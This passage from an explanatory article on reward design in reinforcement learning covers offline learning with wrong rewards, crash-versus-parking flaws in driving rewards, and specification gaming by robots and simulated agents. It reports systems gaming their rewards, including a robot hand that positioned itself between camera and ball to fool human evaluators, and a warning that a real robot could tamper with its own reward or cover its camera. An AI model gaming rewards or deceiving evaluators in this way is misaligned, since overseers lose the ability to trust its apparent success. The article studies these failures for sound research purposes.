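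A wrong constant can also make a learner look better than it is. *DERAIL* (2020) notes that many implementations of imitation learning wrongly give the end of an episode a value of zero, so the sign of the learned reward alone pushes the agent to finish early or late. If that timing happens to suit the task, the agent scores well without having learned what the demonstrator wanted.

The designer can fix the problem by adding c/(1 − γ) instead of c to the reward on the last step. This is the discounted sum of the constthe agent would have received from that step on if the episode had never ended. The discounted total of the added rewards is then c/(1 − γ) however long the episode lasts. This is again potential-based shaping, with the same potential in every state except the terminal one.

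### Offline learning with a useless reward

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards in recorded data with wrong ones and trained about 16,000 agents. They used a reward of zero everywhere, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed, which favours failure.

Three of the tasks used simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, a two-legged walker and the running HalfCheetah. Hopper's true reward is 1 point for each step it stays up, plus a reward for forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. An episode ends if Hopper or the walker falls, but HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy, and "replay" recordings come from many policies of varying quality. The table shows average scores for ATAC, one of the five algorithms, on a scale where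 100 is roughly expert level. "Imitation" means copying the recorded actions without using any reward.

| Recordings | Average in data | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
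| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

When trained on the medium Hopper recordings, policies given any of the three wrong rewards outperformed the policy given the true one. They also kept the robot upright for nearly all of the 1,000 steps, compared with 808 steps with the true reward and 457 in the recordings.

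Robustness to wrong rewards depended on the algorithm. PSPI, which like ATAC is provably pessimistic about unrecorded actions, was similarly robust. The decision transformer, which doesn't explicitly maximise return, was mostly insensitive to the reward. CQL, a popular method, scored 81.4 on the medium walker recordings with the true reward, but only 2.0 with zero rewards and 14.5 with reversed ones.

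Li and colleagues also tested 15 tasks with a simulated robot arm, using 10 clean and 100 noisy recordings for each. When inserting a peg, ATAC succeeded in 82% of attempts with the true reward and 92% with the reversed one. When opening a drawer, it succeeded in 72% with the true reward, 69% with the reversed one and 35% with the zero reward, while plain imitation succeeded in 88%.

### Pessimism and recordings that stop at a fall

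Two things combine to produce these results. One is pessimism: many offline algorithms limit extrapolation error by giving low value estimates to unrecorded actions. ATAC's settings allow estimates as low as twice the worst possible return. With γ = 0.99 and rewards no lower than −1, the worst possible return is −100, so an estimate can fall to −200. A robot trained this way may therefore keep to recorded behaviour that its reward punishes rather than try unrecorded actions. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the recorded data a "survival instinct".

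The other is a bias in the recordings. A recording stops when Hopper falls, so long recordings show good hopping. To stay in familiar situations for 1,000 steps, a policy must keep Hopper upright, and since the recorded robots hop forwards, it moves forwards too. Imitation copies the recorded action at each step without accounting for later steps, so it also copies actions that soon lead to a fall.

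For the robot arm, by contrast, a successful recording carries a signal that the goal has been reached, and the learner treats the goal as a state where it can stay forever. A failed recording just stops at 500 steps. Li and colleagues added the goal signal themselves, and they say the original benchmark, in which every recording has the same length, would generally lack the bias.

### The conditions of the theorem

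Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a restricted problem: get the highest proxy return without ever leaving the recorded data. Their theorem on wrong rewards needs several conditions:

- The recordings cover the states and actions that the truly best policy would visit.
- The proxy rewards lie between −1 and 1.
- The data have a "positive bias". Any policy that solves the restricted problem has a true return within ε of the best possible, and policies that nearly solve it do only slightly worse.
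- Leaving the data a little brings little gain. If a policy may leave by a small amount δ, its extra proxy return κ(δ) shrinks to zero as δ does. The recordings must also cover the solution to the restricted problem.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough, and a smaller δ requires more pessimism.

The true return of the learned policy π̂ then satisfies, with high probability,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε + O(ι),

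where ι is δ + κ(δ) plus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. The policy's (discounted) probability of ever leaving the recorded data is at most ι.

The result depends mostly on the positive bias, and assuming that bias comes close to assuming the result. Li and colleagues give three situations in which the bias holds. If the best policy made all the recordings, staying within them means copying it, whatever the reward. If longer recordings come from better behaviour, as with Hopper, a policy that survives is a good one. And if the proxy is within ε₁ of the true reward on the recorded data, after allowing for potential-based shaping, the bias holds with ε = 2ε₁/(1 − γ). This has the same form as the general bound on return lost to reward errors, except that errors outside the recordings don't count towards ε.

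### Bad behaviour that lasts

Staying alive leads to the right behaviour only if bad behaviour is short-lived. In the HalfCheetah recordings, slow and fast runs both last 1,000 steps, so an agent can stay within the data at either speed. Trained on a mixture of medium and expert recordings, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward but 41.0 with the reversed one. The lower score is about the average of the medium recordings alone, and well below what imitation achieved on the mixture. A car trained on recordings that include hours of safe but pointless waiting could likewise survive by waiting.

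More varied data can make a wrong reward more harmful. The Hopper replay recordings contain many ways to stay upright, some much better than others. ATAC needs a correct reward to identify the better ones, and its score fell from 101.5 with the true reward to 48.1 with the reversed one. The same bias can also work against a correct reward. Li and colleagues warn that the right reward may not fix unwanted behaviour if the recordings favour it.

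*TROFI* (2025), which learns a reward from ranked recordings, reports that rescaling the true reward improved results on the medium HalfCheetah recordings. Rescaling should leave the best policy unchanged, but it apparently made the value estimates easier to learn. Reversing the reward can therefore make little difference to an offline learner on one dataset, while merely changing the reward's scale affects the results on another.

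Some choices in the experiments also favour the wrong rewards. Li and colleagues tuned the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward by measuring the true score, which someone with only a wrong reward could not do. Before training on wrong rewards, they also deleted the step in which Hopper or the walker falls. Otherwise, lying on the ground would have counted as familiar behaviour. The deletion may explain much of the odd result on the random Hopper recordings, where the true reward came last. With the falls deleted for the true reward too, its score rose from 5.6 to 18.8, about level with the random reward.

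A separate safety test used the ordinary task rewards on 16 datasets from which the researchers had removed every unsafe step. ATAC kept within the safety limit on nine datasets, while the best specialised method for each dataset did so on seven. But deleting unsafe steps from the data does not reliably keep the robot from taking them, since ATAC's safety cost was more than five times the limit on two tasks that involved driving in a circle.

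Some benchmarks can be solved without a meaningful reward, so Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a routine check. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used this check to exclude datasets on which the reward makes little difference.

### From recordings to new trials

The protection weakens once the robot starts learning from new trials. A Hopper trained offline on the reversed reward, for example, will sooner or later fall during these trials. The fall then becomes part of its data, so pessimism no longer discourages falling. Since the robot loses points for every step it stays upright and a fall ends the episode, falling scores better than staying up. Li and colleagues therefore limit their claim to offline learning, and say that learning from new trials needs a reward that is right well beyond the recorded behaviour.

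Evidence from physical robots is indirect, since Li and colleagues worked in simulation and left the use of camera recordings to future research. In *Robometer* (2026), a real arm learned two tasks offline from a mixture of expert and poor recordings, with rewards from a reward model. On Li's account, the reward should matter in such a mixture if the poor attempts last as long as the good ones. *Robometer* also reports robots learning from new trials with an older reward model, RoboReward, which often gave the top score for an unrelated task, such as picking up the wrong object. This cut attempts short and reinforced the mistake. Tan and colleagues expect a risk of undeserved high scores whenever a robot practises with a learned reward, because its policy will inevitably reach situations that the reward model's training data did not cover.

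## What goes wrong when people write a reward for driving?

Cars trained by reinforcement learning usually practise in simulators, where they keep running new trials, so they lack the protection that fixed recordings can give. Many driving rewards are short handwritten formulas, so a reader can work out on paper which behaviour scores best. Knox and colleagues did this for the papers in their survey and found the same few mistakes in most of them.

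### Why a trip is hard to score

A driving reward has to combine outcomes that come in different units, such as metres of progress, minutes of delay, litres of fuel and injuries. Even progress is hard to define. Knox and colleagues tried using the share of the route the car has covered. Under this measure, a car that always stops exactly halfway scores the same as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. They would much rather use the second car for their own commutes. The harm of ending up in the wrong place also depends on the passenger's plans. A person on the way to a drug store may need medicine urgently or only want a snack.

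Traffic law and passenger comfort are also hard to express in a reward. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, and there is no obvious rate for converting one into another. A driver who brakes late can frighten passengers even if the car was never in danger. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found no industry standard that defines safe driving in a form a reward designer could use, and the prevailing comfort standard measures vibrations in the passenger's spine.

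The passenger, the taxi company, the regulator and the cyclist in the next lane may also want different things from the same trip.

Finally, much of a trip's value comes at its end. A half-hour drive with ten decisions a second contains 18,000 actions, and the car reaches its destination only after the last one. Because success comes so late, designers are tempted to use reward shaping.

### Rewards for driving style

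Knox and colleagues condensed their criticisms into eight checks. Failing any of the first five means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last three is only a warning.

The first check is for unsafe reward shaping. Standard textbooks on artificial intelligence and reinforcement learning advise designers to reward what they want to achieve, not how they think the learner should achieve it. At least 13 of the 19 publications went against this advice. Some rewarded the car for overtaking or for keeping away from other vehicles. Others penalised lane changes, distance from the lane centre or any turn of the steering wheel. The behaviours these rewards encourage often accompany good driving, but a car penalised for changing lanes has an incentive to stay in its lane even when a pedestrian at the roadside starts to behave unpredictably.

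A penalty for using fuel can also discourage a good manoeuvre, such as accelerating out of danger. But people want to save fuel, so the penalty has a correct weight, which would be far too small to outweigh a collision. Few people care about staying in the lane centre for its own sake, so there is no real benefit when a car gives up safety to earn reward for it.

Potential-based shaping would have left the best policy unchanged. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the shaped rewards in detail, and none of the eight papers discussed such a guarantee or separated the shaping from the true reward. Only one discussed the harm from shaping. In that paper, a car trained for a racing video game always steered toward the middle of the track, which the reward encouraged, instead of taking the best line. Only three papers reported the returns of their learned policies. Without the returns, readers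 can't easily tell whether frequent collisions come from the reward or from a weak learner.

### Crash halfway or stay parked?

The second check compares a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking place. Knox and colleagues presume that everyone affected would prefer the parked car to a guaranteed crash. They estimated the undiscounted returns of both trips under nine reward functions, filling gaps in the papers with assumptions such as a 1-kilometre route.

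| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving (CARLA) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving (CIRL) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City driving with a target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| City driving with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
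| Driving among pedestrians (LeTS-Drive) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

In the first seven rows, crashing scores higher than staying parked because the crash penalties are tiny compared with the rewards for progress. Real-world safety standards don't apply to the racing game. The first row is the reward from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre and subtracts about 2 points for a total wreck in the opposite lane, so two metres of driving make up for the wreck. In the second row, a car at 60 km/h gets 600 points a second and loses 100 for hitting another vehicle, so a sixth of a second of driving at that speed makes up for the collision.

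The car in the first row also keeps the 500 points it earned before the crash. Under potential-based shaping it would lose them, because the potential falls to zero when the episode ends. Its total return would then be about −2, which is worse than parking. The designer would need to add a separate reward for arriving to make driving worthwhile.

Discounting would not reverse the seven rankings, because the crash penalty comes last and discounting shrinks it more than the progress rewards before it.

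A small crash penalty is also dangerous when something blocks the road. Abouelazm and colleagues point out in their 2024 review that a car may then crash into the obstacle instead of waiting. The cause is the same as for the robot arm that lost a point per second until it hit the cabinet. The roundabout reward subtracts 1 point per second and 10 points for a collision. If the expected wait is much longer than ten seconds, the car loses fewer points by crashing immediately.

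### The crash rate at which driving breaks even

Two rewards passed the second check, those for crossing an intersection and for driving among pedestrians. The third check is stricter. It finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. Let p be the probability that a trip succeeds, and suppose that every other trip ends in a crash halfway. At the indifference point,

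G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash),

where G is the return of each kind of trip. Rearranging gives

p/(1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(parked)].

The left-hand side is the number of successful trips per crash. For the intersection it is (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 1), or about 5, so a car that crashes once for every five successful crossings does as well as one that stays parked. The crossing is about 20 metres long. Counting the half-length trip that ends in the crash, the break-even rate is one crash per 110 metres. LeTS-Drive comes out at 25 successful trips of 40 metres, or one crash per 1.02 kilometres. (The published appendix prints its crash return as −515.71, but the reward formula and the final result both fit −2,342.)

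The calculation becomes simpler if parking returns 0 and the car earns its reward evenly along the route. Suppose a successful trip of L kilometres returns R and a crash costs C. A crash halfway then returns R/2 − C, so

p/(1 − p) = (C − R/2)/R = C/R − 1/2.

Adding the half trip before the crash cancels the −1/2, which leaves a break-even rate of one crash per

(C/R) · L kilometres.

If C is smaller than R/2, even a trip that is certain to crash halfway scores higher than parking.

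Knox and colleagues estimated crash rates for American drivers from police-reported collisions. Their estimates work out to about one crash per 75,000 kilometres for sober drivers aged 16 and 17, and roughly one per 2,000 kilometres for drunk drivers of the same age, whose risk they assumed to be 37 times higher. They treat these groups as very rough bounds on the risk that American society accepts, since the law lets sober teenagers drive but forbids drunk driving. LeTS-Drive had the strictest of the nine rewards, yet its break-even rate allows 2,000 times as many crashes as they estimate for the drunk teenagers.

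If successfully completing a 1-kilometre route earns a return of 1, the crash penalty would have to be 2,000 to match the drunk teenager and 75,000 to match the sober one. For a 10-kilometre route with the same success return, the penalties would be 200 and 7,500.

### The same test on a reward from 2026

These rewards date from 2017 to 2020, but the pattern has not disappeared. In March 2026, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated car to drive with the help of a network that predicts how the scene will change. The reward has four parts:

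- 1 point for each unit of distance (presumably a metre) along the lane;
- up to 0.1 points per step for speed;
- a penalty for distance from the lane centre;
- a bonus for completing the route, or a penalty of 40 for a crash or for leaving the road.

A car parked in the centre of its lane scores 0. If it drives along the centre instead, it earns enough to offset a crash penalty within 40 metres, or slightly sooner with the speed reward. On any route longer than 80 metres, crashing halfway therefore scores higher than staying parked. The paper doesn't give the size of the completion bonus, but a bonus could only make risky driving more attractive.

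The paper's results show how little failed trips reduce the score. A version that used only camera images completed 17% of its routes and still averaged 176.5 points, while the best version completed 49% and averaged 217.2. For the break-even rate to reach the level of a sober teenager, the penalty would have to rise from 40 to about 75 million points. Even reaching the drunk teenager's level would take a penalty of 2 million.

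All versions were trained on the same reward, so the better predictions may still have caused the higher success rate. But a high return under this reward is not evidence that a car should be on the road.

### Would a large penalty keep the car parked?

A crash penalty in the millions could prevent the car from ever learning to drive. Early in training, the car crashes constantly. If the penalty for a crash is 75,000 times the reward for driving a kilometre, a car that crashes once per kilometre scores far higher by standing still. This remains true if it halves its crash rate, so the reward gives it no incentive to keep practising. Knox and colleagues accept that a learner could get stuck in this way. Standing still would be the correct choice at that stage, because the car's driving is still too dangerous.

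They reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or use explicit shaping. They also argue that a lenient penalty is not a general solution, because the effect of a penalty depends on how well the car currently drives. If the car crashes once per kilometre, a penalty worth half a kilometre of progress still makes driving worthwhile. If it crashes once per 100 kilometres, the same penalty barely reduces the reward for driving. A suitable penalty would have to grow as the car improves, but the true reward defines the task and shouldn't depend on the learner's skill.

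Knox and colleagues therefore suggest setting the true crash penalty at the level people want, but starting training with a smaller one and raising it to the full value as the policy improves. Training then ends with the true reward, so the best policy is again the best one under that reward. If the policy still keeps the car parked at that point, it isn't safe enough to drive.

They didn't test this proposal and leave a demonstration to future work. A rare but enormous penalty also makes returns hard to estimate. Suppose a car crashes on one in 75,000 trips, earns 1 for each success and loses 75,000 for a crash. Estimating its average return with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 300,000 trips, because the estimate depends nearly entirely on a handful of crashes.

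Penalising risk before a collision gives the learner earlier warning. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) did this with a penalty that grows as the car gets too close to another vehicle or an obstacle, taking speed and direction into account. Their crash penalty also rises with speed, doubling from standstill to top speed. They did not penalise a car for running out of time, since waiting at an intersection can be correct. They kept a high weight on progress because giving it the lowest weight risks a car that always stands still.

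In simulated intersections without traffic lights, this reward led to 21% fewer collisions on average than the rewards its designers compared it with. However, a penalty for closeness counts as shaping under Knox's first check, and it isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. The designers also still had to tune the weight of the crash penalty by trial and error.

Other designers end the episode when the car stops moving. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) lists 11 papers with such a rule. If driving earns positive rewards, a car that stands still loses the chance to collect more. The rule can also punish cars that have good reason to wait, so the city-driving reward with a target speed exempts cars behind an obstacle or at a red light.

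### Loopholes, gaps and double counting

The fourth check is to look for reward loopholes in the behaviour of trained policies. An evaluator takes a recorded trip with some undesirable behaviour, changes it just enough to remove that behaviour, and compares the two returns. If the worse trip scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers. They suspect that designers had already noticed such failures and adjusted the reward, since all eight teams that described their process had tuned it by trial and error, which is the warning sign in the seventh check.

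Rewards may still have milder loopholes. In a 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues note that many rewards measure progress by speed or distance travelled, so a car can collect them while driving away from its destination. They recommend measuring distance along the planned route instead. Straight-line distance to the goal is also a poor measure, because roads bend.

The fifth check is for missing outcomes. A reward that leaves out passenger comfort, for example, treats a smooth ride and a violent one as equally good. Of the ten rewards that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, they judged that each lacked at least one outcome that matters. Most of the ten included some form of travel time, collisions and progress.

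Adding terms can make a reward count the same outcome twice, which is the problem the sixth check is meant to catch. A collision penalty and a penalty for repair costs both include damage to the car, so together they may give it too much weight. The designer can't simply delete either one, because the collision penalty also covers injured people and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) recommends first deciding what counts as a successful trip and then adding only the terms needed, since extra terms can conflict and make tuning harder.

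The eighth check is whether the designers have published the full problem specification, not only the reward formula. Only one of the ten papers did so thoroughly, and Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details from the other papers' authors. Without these details, nobody else can do the calculations in the table.

A badly ranked pair of trips proves that a reward has a fault, but the checks can't certify a reward, because ranking one pair correctly proves little about the others. Abouelazm and colleagues object that some checks are impractical to do by hand, particularly the search for unintended incentives in complex traffic. They propose starting from software that generates dangerous traffic situations, which could become part of an automatic test.

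### Putting a price on everything

Even a complete list of outcomes needs weights. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so the designer can add them without weights. The return of a trip would be the expected change in net profit for everyone it affects, including people outside the car. Rewards for stock trading and tax collection are already expressed in money, but Knox and colleagues knew of no driving reward that was.

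Outcomes without a market price would need an estimate of what people would pay to gain or avoid them. For deaths, government agencies already use such a figure, the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation set it at $11.6 million in 2020. The figure is a way of valuing small risks, not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, they would together pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death.

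Money makes the indifference point easier to interpret. Suppose a trip is worth $1 per kilometre to everyone involved, after fuel and other costs, and the average crash costs $20,000. The formula then gives a break-even rate of one crash per 20,000 kilometres, which is between the rates for the drunk and the sober teenager. Someone who finds this too lenient can dispute the $20,000 as an estimate of hospital bills, repairs and suffering, but would have no similar way to check a crash penalty of 40 points.

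Expressing the reward in money still leaves hard judgements. Someone has to put a price on a passenger's fear or an hour lost in court, and may count costs to the police or the courts twice. Willingness to pay also depends on income, so a reward based on it could give more weight to five minutes of a rich passenger's time than to five minutes of a poor pedestrian's, unless the designer uses the same price for everyone. Breaking even is also a low standard, because a car may be worth more than no car and still be worse than a human driver.

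The main alternative to weighting the goals is to rank them. In a lexicographic order, the car considers a less important goal only after it has dealt with the more important ones. If safety came first and the order were applied strictly, the car would stay parked, since any movement adds some risk. Designers therefore set thresholds for what is safe enough, but these also need tuning by hand. Abouelazm and colleagues favour rulebooks, which rank traffic rules by priority but can leave some pairs of rules unordered. They borrowed this idea for their 2025 reward, but turned the ranks back into weights because the learner needed a single number.

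### How far practice has changed

The review by Delavari and colleagues covers about 100 papers that used the CARLA simulator, several times as many as Knox's survey. Its list of reward terms cites 72 papers for a collision penalty, 59 for a term that controls speed, and 38 for a penalty on straying from the lane centre or planned path. It cites only 26 for a reward for reaching the goal, 7 for a penalty on breaking traffic rules, and 4 for a penalty on jerky movement. None of the named categories covers fuel, wear or pollution. Fuel would be the easiest outcome to price, but the 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues also found that designers consistently ignored economic costs.

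More designers thus reward the car for staying in the middle of its lane than for arriving. Knox warns against this preference for driving style over outcomes in the first check. The pattern was still common in the literature that Delavari and colleagues reviewed in 2025, though the count can't show a trend because it mixes papers from before and after Knox's survey. Delavari and colleagues also criticise researchers for adding several goals into one number, which hides the trade-offs, and for testing only a few handwritten variants of a reward.

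The list omits the size of the collision penalties. The 2026 reward would count among the 72 with a collision penalty, yet its crash penalty is only as large as the reward for driving 40 metres. Finding out whether newer rewards are any safer than the nine in the table would therefore require repeating the calculation for them.

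## What does a physical body add to the problem?

A driving simulator stores the exact position of every car, so a reward function can check whether two have touched. A video game keeps its own score. A physical robot has to measure its reward with cameras and other sensors, which can miss or misread what happened. Someone also has to put the objects back after each attempt, the motors wear out, and a bad movement can hurt a bystander.

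### Rewards measured by sensors

*Problem and Setup*, a hobbyist's project log, describes a home-built robot that learned from driving around how to avoid obstacles. It earned nothing for driving and lost points for each collision, which an accelerometer detected. Because the penalty depended on jolts, a robot that pushed slowly against a cushion might have escaped it.

A robot trained on human judgments of video can learn behavior that only looks right from the camera's angle. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports on a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People compared pairs of short video clips and picked the one closer to the goal, and the hand trained on a reward model fitted to their choices rather than on a formula. It learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, where it only appeared to be grasping the ball. To correct this, the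 researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the evaluators to judge.

The trick works because a single camera image does not record depth. A point x to the side of the camera's centre line and z in front of the lens appears at fx/z in the image, where f is the focal length. A finger 2 centimetres off the centre line and 40 centimetres away therefore covers a spot on the ball 3 centimetres off the line and 60 centimetres away. More comparisons from the same angle would not have helped, because the evaluators could not see the difference they were supposed to judge. On a physical robot, a second camera or pressure sensors in the fingertips could supply the missing information, though a reward based on pressure alone would also credit the hand for squeezing the edge of the table.

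Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) warn in *Specification gaming* that a robot in the real world may also be able to change the reward itself. Designers commonly assume that the learner's actions can't affect the task specification. This is true in a sealed simulator, but a real reward function is stored on a computer and the preferences behind it are in people's heads, and a robot may be able to affect both. For example, an arm that can reach its own camera could turn or cover it.

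Dharna and colleagues recount a case from 2002 that happened on physical equipment, though it involved neither a robot nor reinforcement learning. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, to set the switches between transistors on a circuit board. They wanted a steady 25-kilohertz oscillator and had removed the capacitors that normally set the frequency. The score rewarded any measurable signal, closeness to the target frequency, and steadiness over a 2-millisecond sample.

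The winning circuit had a near-perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was acting as a radio receiver, using the tracks on the board as an antenna and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. Those waves were stable enough over 2 milliseconds to score well. In Pan's terms, the score had the wrong scope, because it measured steadiness over too short a time. A simulation of the circuit would be very unlikely to include the computers in the room, so this exploit was available only on real hardware.

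### A flipped brick and a circling bicycle

Even with perfect sensors, the designer has to decide which measurement stands for success. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. A reward for stacking alone taught it nothing, because random movements almost never produce a stack. They therefore added rewards for the stages on the way:

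| Stage | Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Fingertips close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | First brick on top of the second | 1 |

The designers assumed that the brick could only get 3 centimetres above the table if the arm was holding it. During development, however, the arm collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over, because the program measured the height from the wrong point on the brick. According to Krakovna and colleagues, this point was on the underside, which faces up after a flip.

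Popov and colleagues do not describe how they repaired the reward. Measuring from the brick's centre would be an obvious correction. Krakovna and colleagues suggest defining a finished stack more fully, by requiring that the top of the red brick be above its underside and that the underside line up with the top of the blue brick. They add that a designer can easily miss one of these conditions.

Popov's team encountered two other failures. In one, the arm grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, it held on to the brick because letting go would have lost it the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. With the values in the table, holding on is a mistake even under the proxy reward. If letting go means ten steps without reward, the arm loses 2.5 points. A stacked brick then earns 0.75 more per step than a held one, so the arm recovers the loss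 within four steps. Flipping the brick also earns less than stacking it, 0.25 per step rather than 1. The best policy under the full reward would therefore have stacked the brick, but the bonuses let the learner settle on an easier behaviour first.

Adding continuous rewards for getting closer, first to the brick and then to the stacking position, solved the full task. The researchers also found a way to do without these intermediate rewards. They had a trained controller perform part of the task, then started the learner from the point the controller had reached. Some episodes therefore began with the stack nearly complete, so chance movements could finish it. The learner then mastered the task in every run within a million steps, using only the stacking reward, which gives nothing for flipping the brick.

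*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a learner that had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal a kilometre away. In the first experiments, it received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It was exploiting the reward rule, not a bad measurement. The bicycle was a computer model, although the paper's abstract calls the task a "real-world problem".

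Suppose the reward is 1 point for each metre of progress towards the goal, with no penalty for moving away. On a lap with a radius of 50 metres, the bicycle gets about 100 metres closer to the goal and then moves the same distance away, so it earns about 100 points. Ten laps earn as much as riding all the way to the goal. Circling earns reward more slowly than the direct route, since each lap is 314 metres long, but the bicycle can keep earning it indefinitely.

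If each metre ridden away from the goal were penalised as much as each metre ridden toward it was rewarded, the net reward for each lap would be zero. This is potential-based shaping without discounting, and Ng and colleagues gave a version that also holds with discounting. Randløv and Alstrøm attributed the circling to the missing penalty and eventually got the bicycle to its goal.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed CycleRL, which trains a controller in a simulator for use on a real bicycle. Its reward combines balance, steering and how closely the bicycle keeps to a target speed. Because it rewards following commands rather than gaining distance, riding in circles should bring no extra reward unless someone commands a turn.

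### Resets and the end of an attempt

A simulator can put a brick back on the table instantly. Popov and colleagues needed just under 10 million steps to learn the full task from scratch, which they estimated would take less than 10 hours of practice on 16 robots. But those steps make up about 67,000 episodes. If a person took ten seconds to put the bricks back each time, the resets would take 185 hours in total, compared with 139 hours of movement across the 16 robots.

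Engineers therefore try to make robots start over without help. The hobby robot backed up and turned around after every collision. Lindahl (2024) describes a larger system from Carnegie Mellon University. With minimal human intervention, a four-legged robot practised tasks such as sweeping an object into a marked area and moving a chair to a table. The researchers guided it towards useful contact with objects, gave it basic knowledge of the tasks, and used a reward that combined human understanding with detailed sensor readings.

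If a robot learns to do its own resets, the reward for resetting can also be wrong. Suppose an arm practises stacking one brick on another, and is then rewarded for returning the brick to any position on the table. It might always leave the brick right beside the other one, where the next attempt is easiest. Its success rate would rise, but it would not have learned to stack a brick from across the table.

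A robot also needs a rule for ending an attempt. The trials with RoboReward showed that a reward model making this decision can stop the robot too early.

Termination rules can also define part of the task. In the standard simulation of a walking humanoid, an episode ends when the torso drops below a set height. Dharna and colleagues explain that this saves computing time and keeps the thrashing after a fall from lowering the score for the good steps before it. Batra and colleagues removed the rule while searching for unusual gaits, which they sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They thought a value of zero for both feet would be impossible. But the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Its feet hardly ever touched the ground.

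The task was to move forward as fast as possible, which does not require using feet. The height limit had added that requirement. On a real humanoid, this gait would begin with a fall that could break the robot, so the same search would need some other protection from the start.

### Physics that exists only in the simulator

Simulators avoid most of the delay and damage caused by resets and falls, but their physics is approximate, and a learner can exploit the errors. Dharna and colleagues describe a game of hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, the physics engine that Popov's team also used. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the program let players push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

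Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated walking robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argue that the underlying problem is a false assumption about the environment, which can also occur outside simulators. A system that manages real traffic, for instance, might rely on road infrastructure whose software has security holes.

The effect of simulator errors has the same form as that of reward errors. Let J_sim(π) be the expected true return of a policy in the simulator and J_real(π) its expected true return on the machine. Then

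J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + D(π),

where D(π) is the return that the policy owes to errors in the simulated physics. Training in the simulator favours policies with a large D(π), even if the reward function is perfect. On the machine D(π) disappears. A real ramp stays on its side of the wall, and a real player standing on a box can't push itself through the air.

The simulator may be a trained network, like the one that predicted the scene for the simulated car with the 40-point crash penalty. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a program to play the video game Doom entirely inside such a network. In some attempts the program moved in a way that kept the monsters from ever shooting, and it could put out fireballs as they formed, neither of which was possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber warned that such policies usually fail in the real environment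 because they learn to reach situations where the network's predictions are wrong.

A common countermeasure is domain randomisation, which changes the simulated physics from one episode to the next. OpenAI did this for a robot hand that turned objects in its fingers, varying the objects' size and mass, the friction, the strength of the motors and gravity. A trick that depends on one friction value fails in most episodes, so its average return is low. But a policy can still gain reward by exploiting an error that all versions of the simulation share. For example, a simulator that lets players push themselves through the air will do so at any level of friction.

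Randomisation did not make the simulation match reality completely. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's state-of-the-art system gives robots humanlike dexterity* reported a measurable performance gap between the simulated hand and the real one in one of two tests. Popov and colleagues, however, reported that performance and learning speed on the physical arm generally matched the simulation well in their first comparisons.

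### Why walking robots have so many penalties

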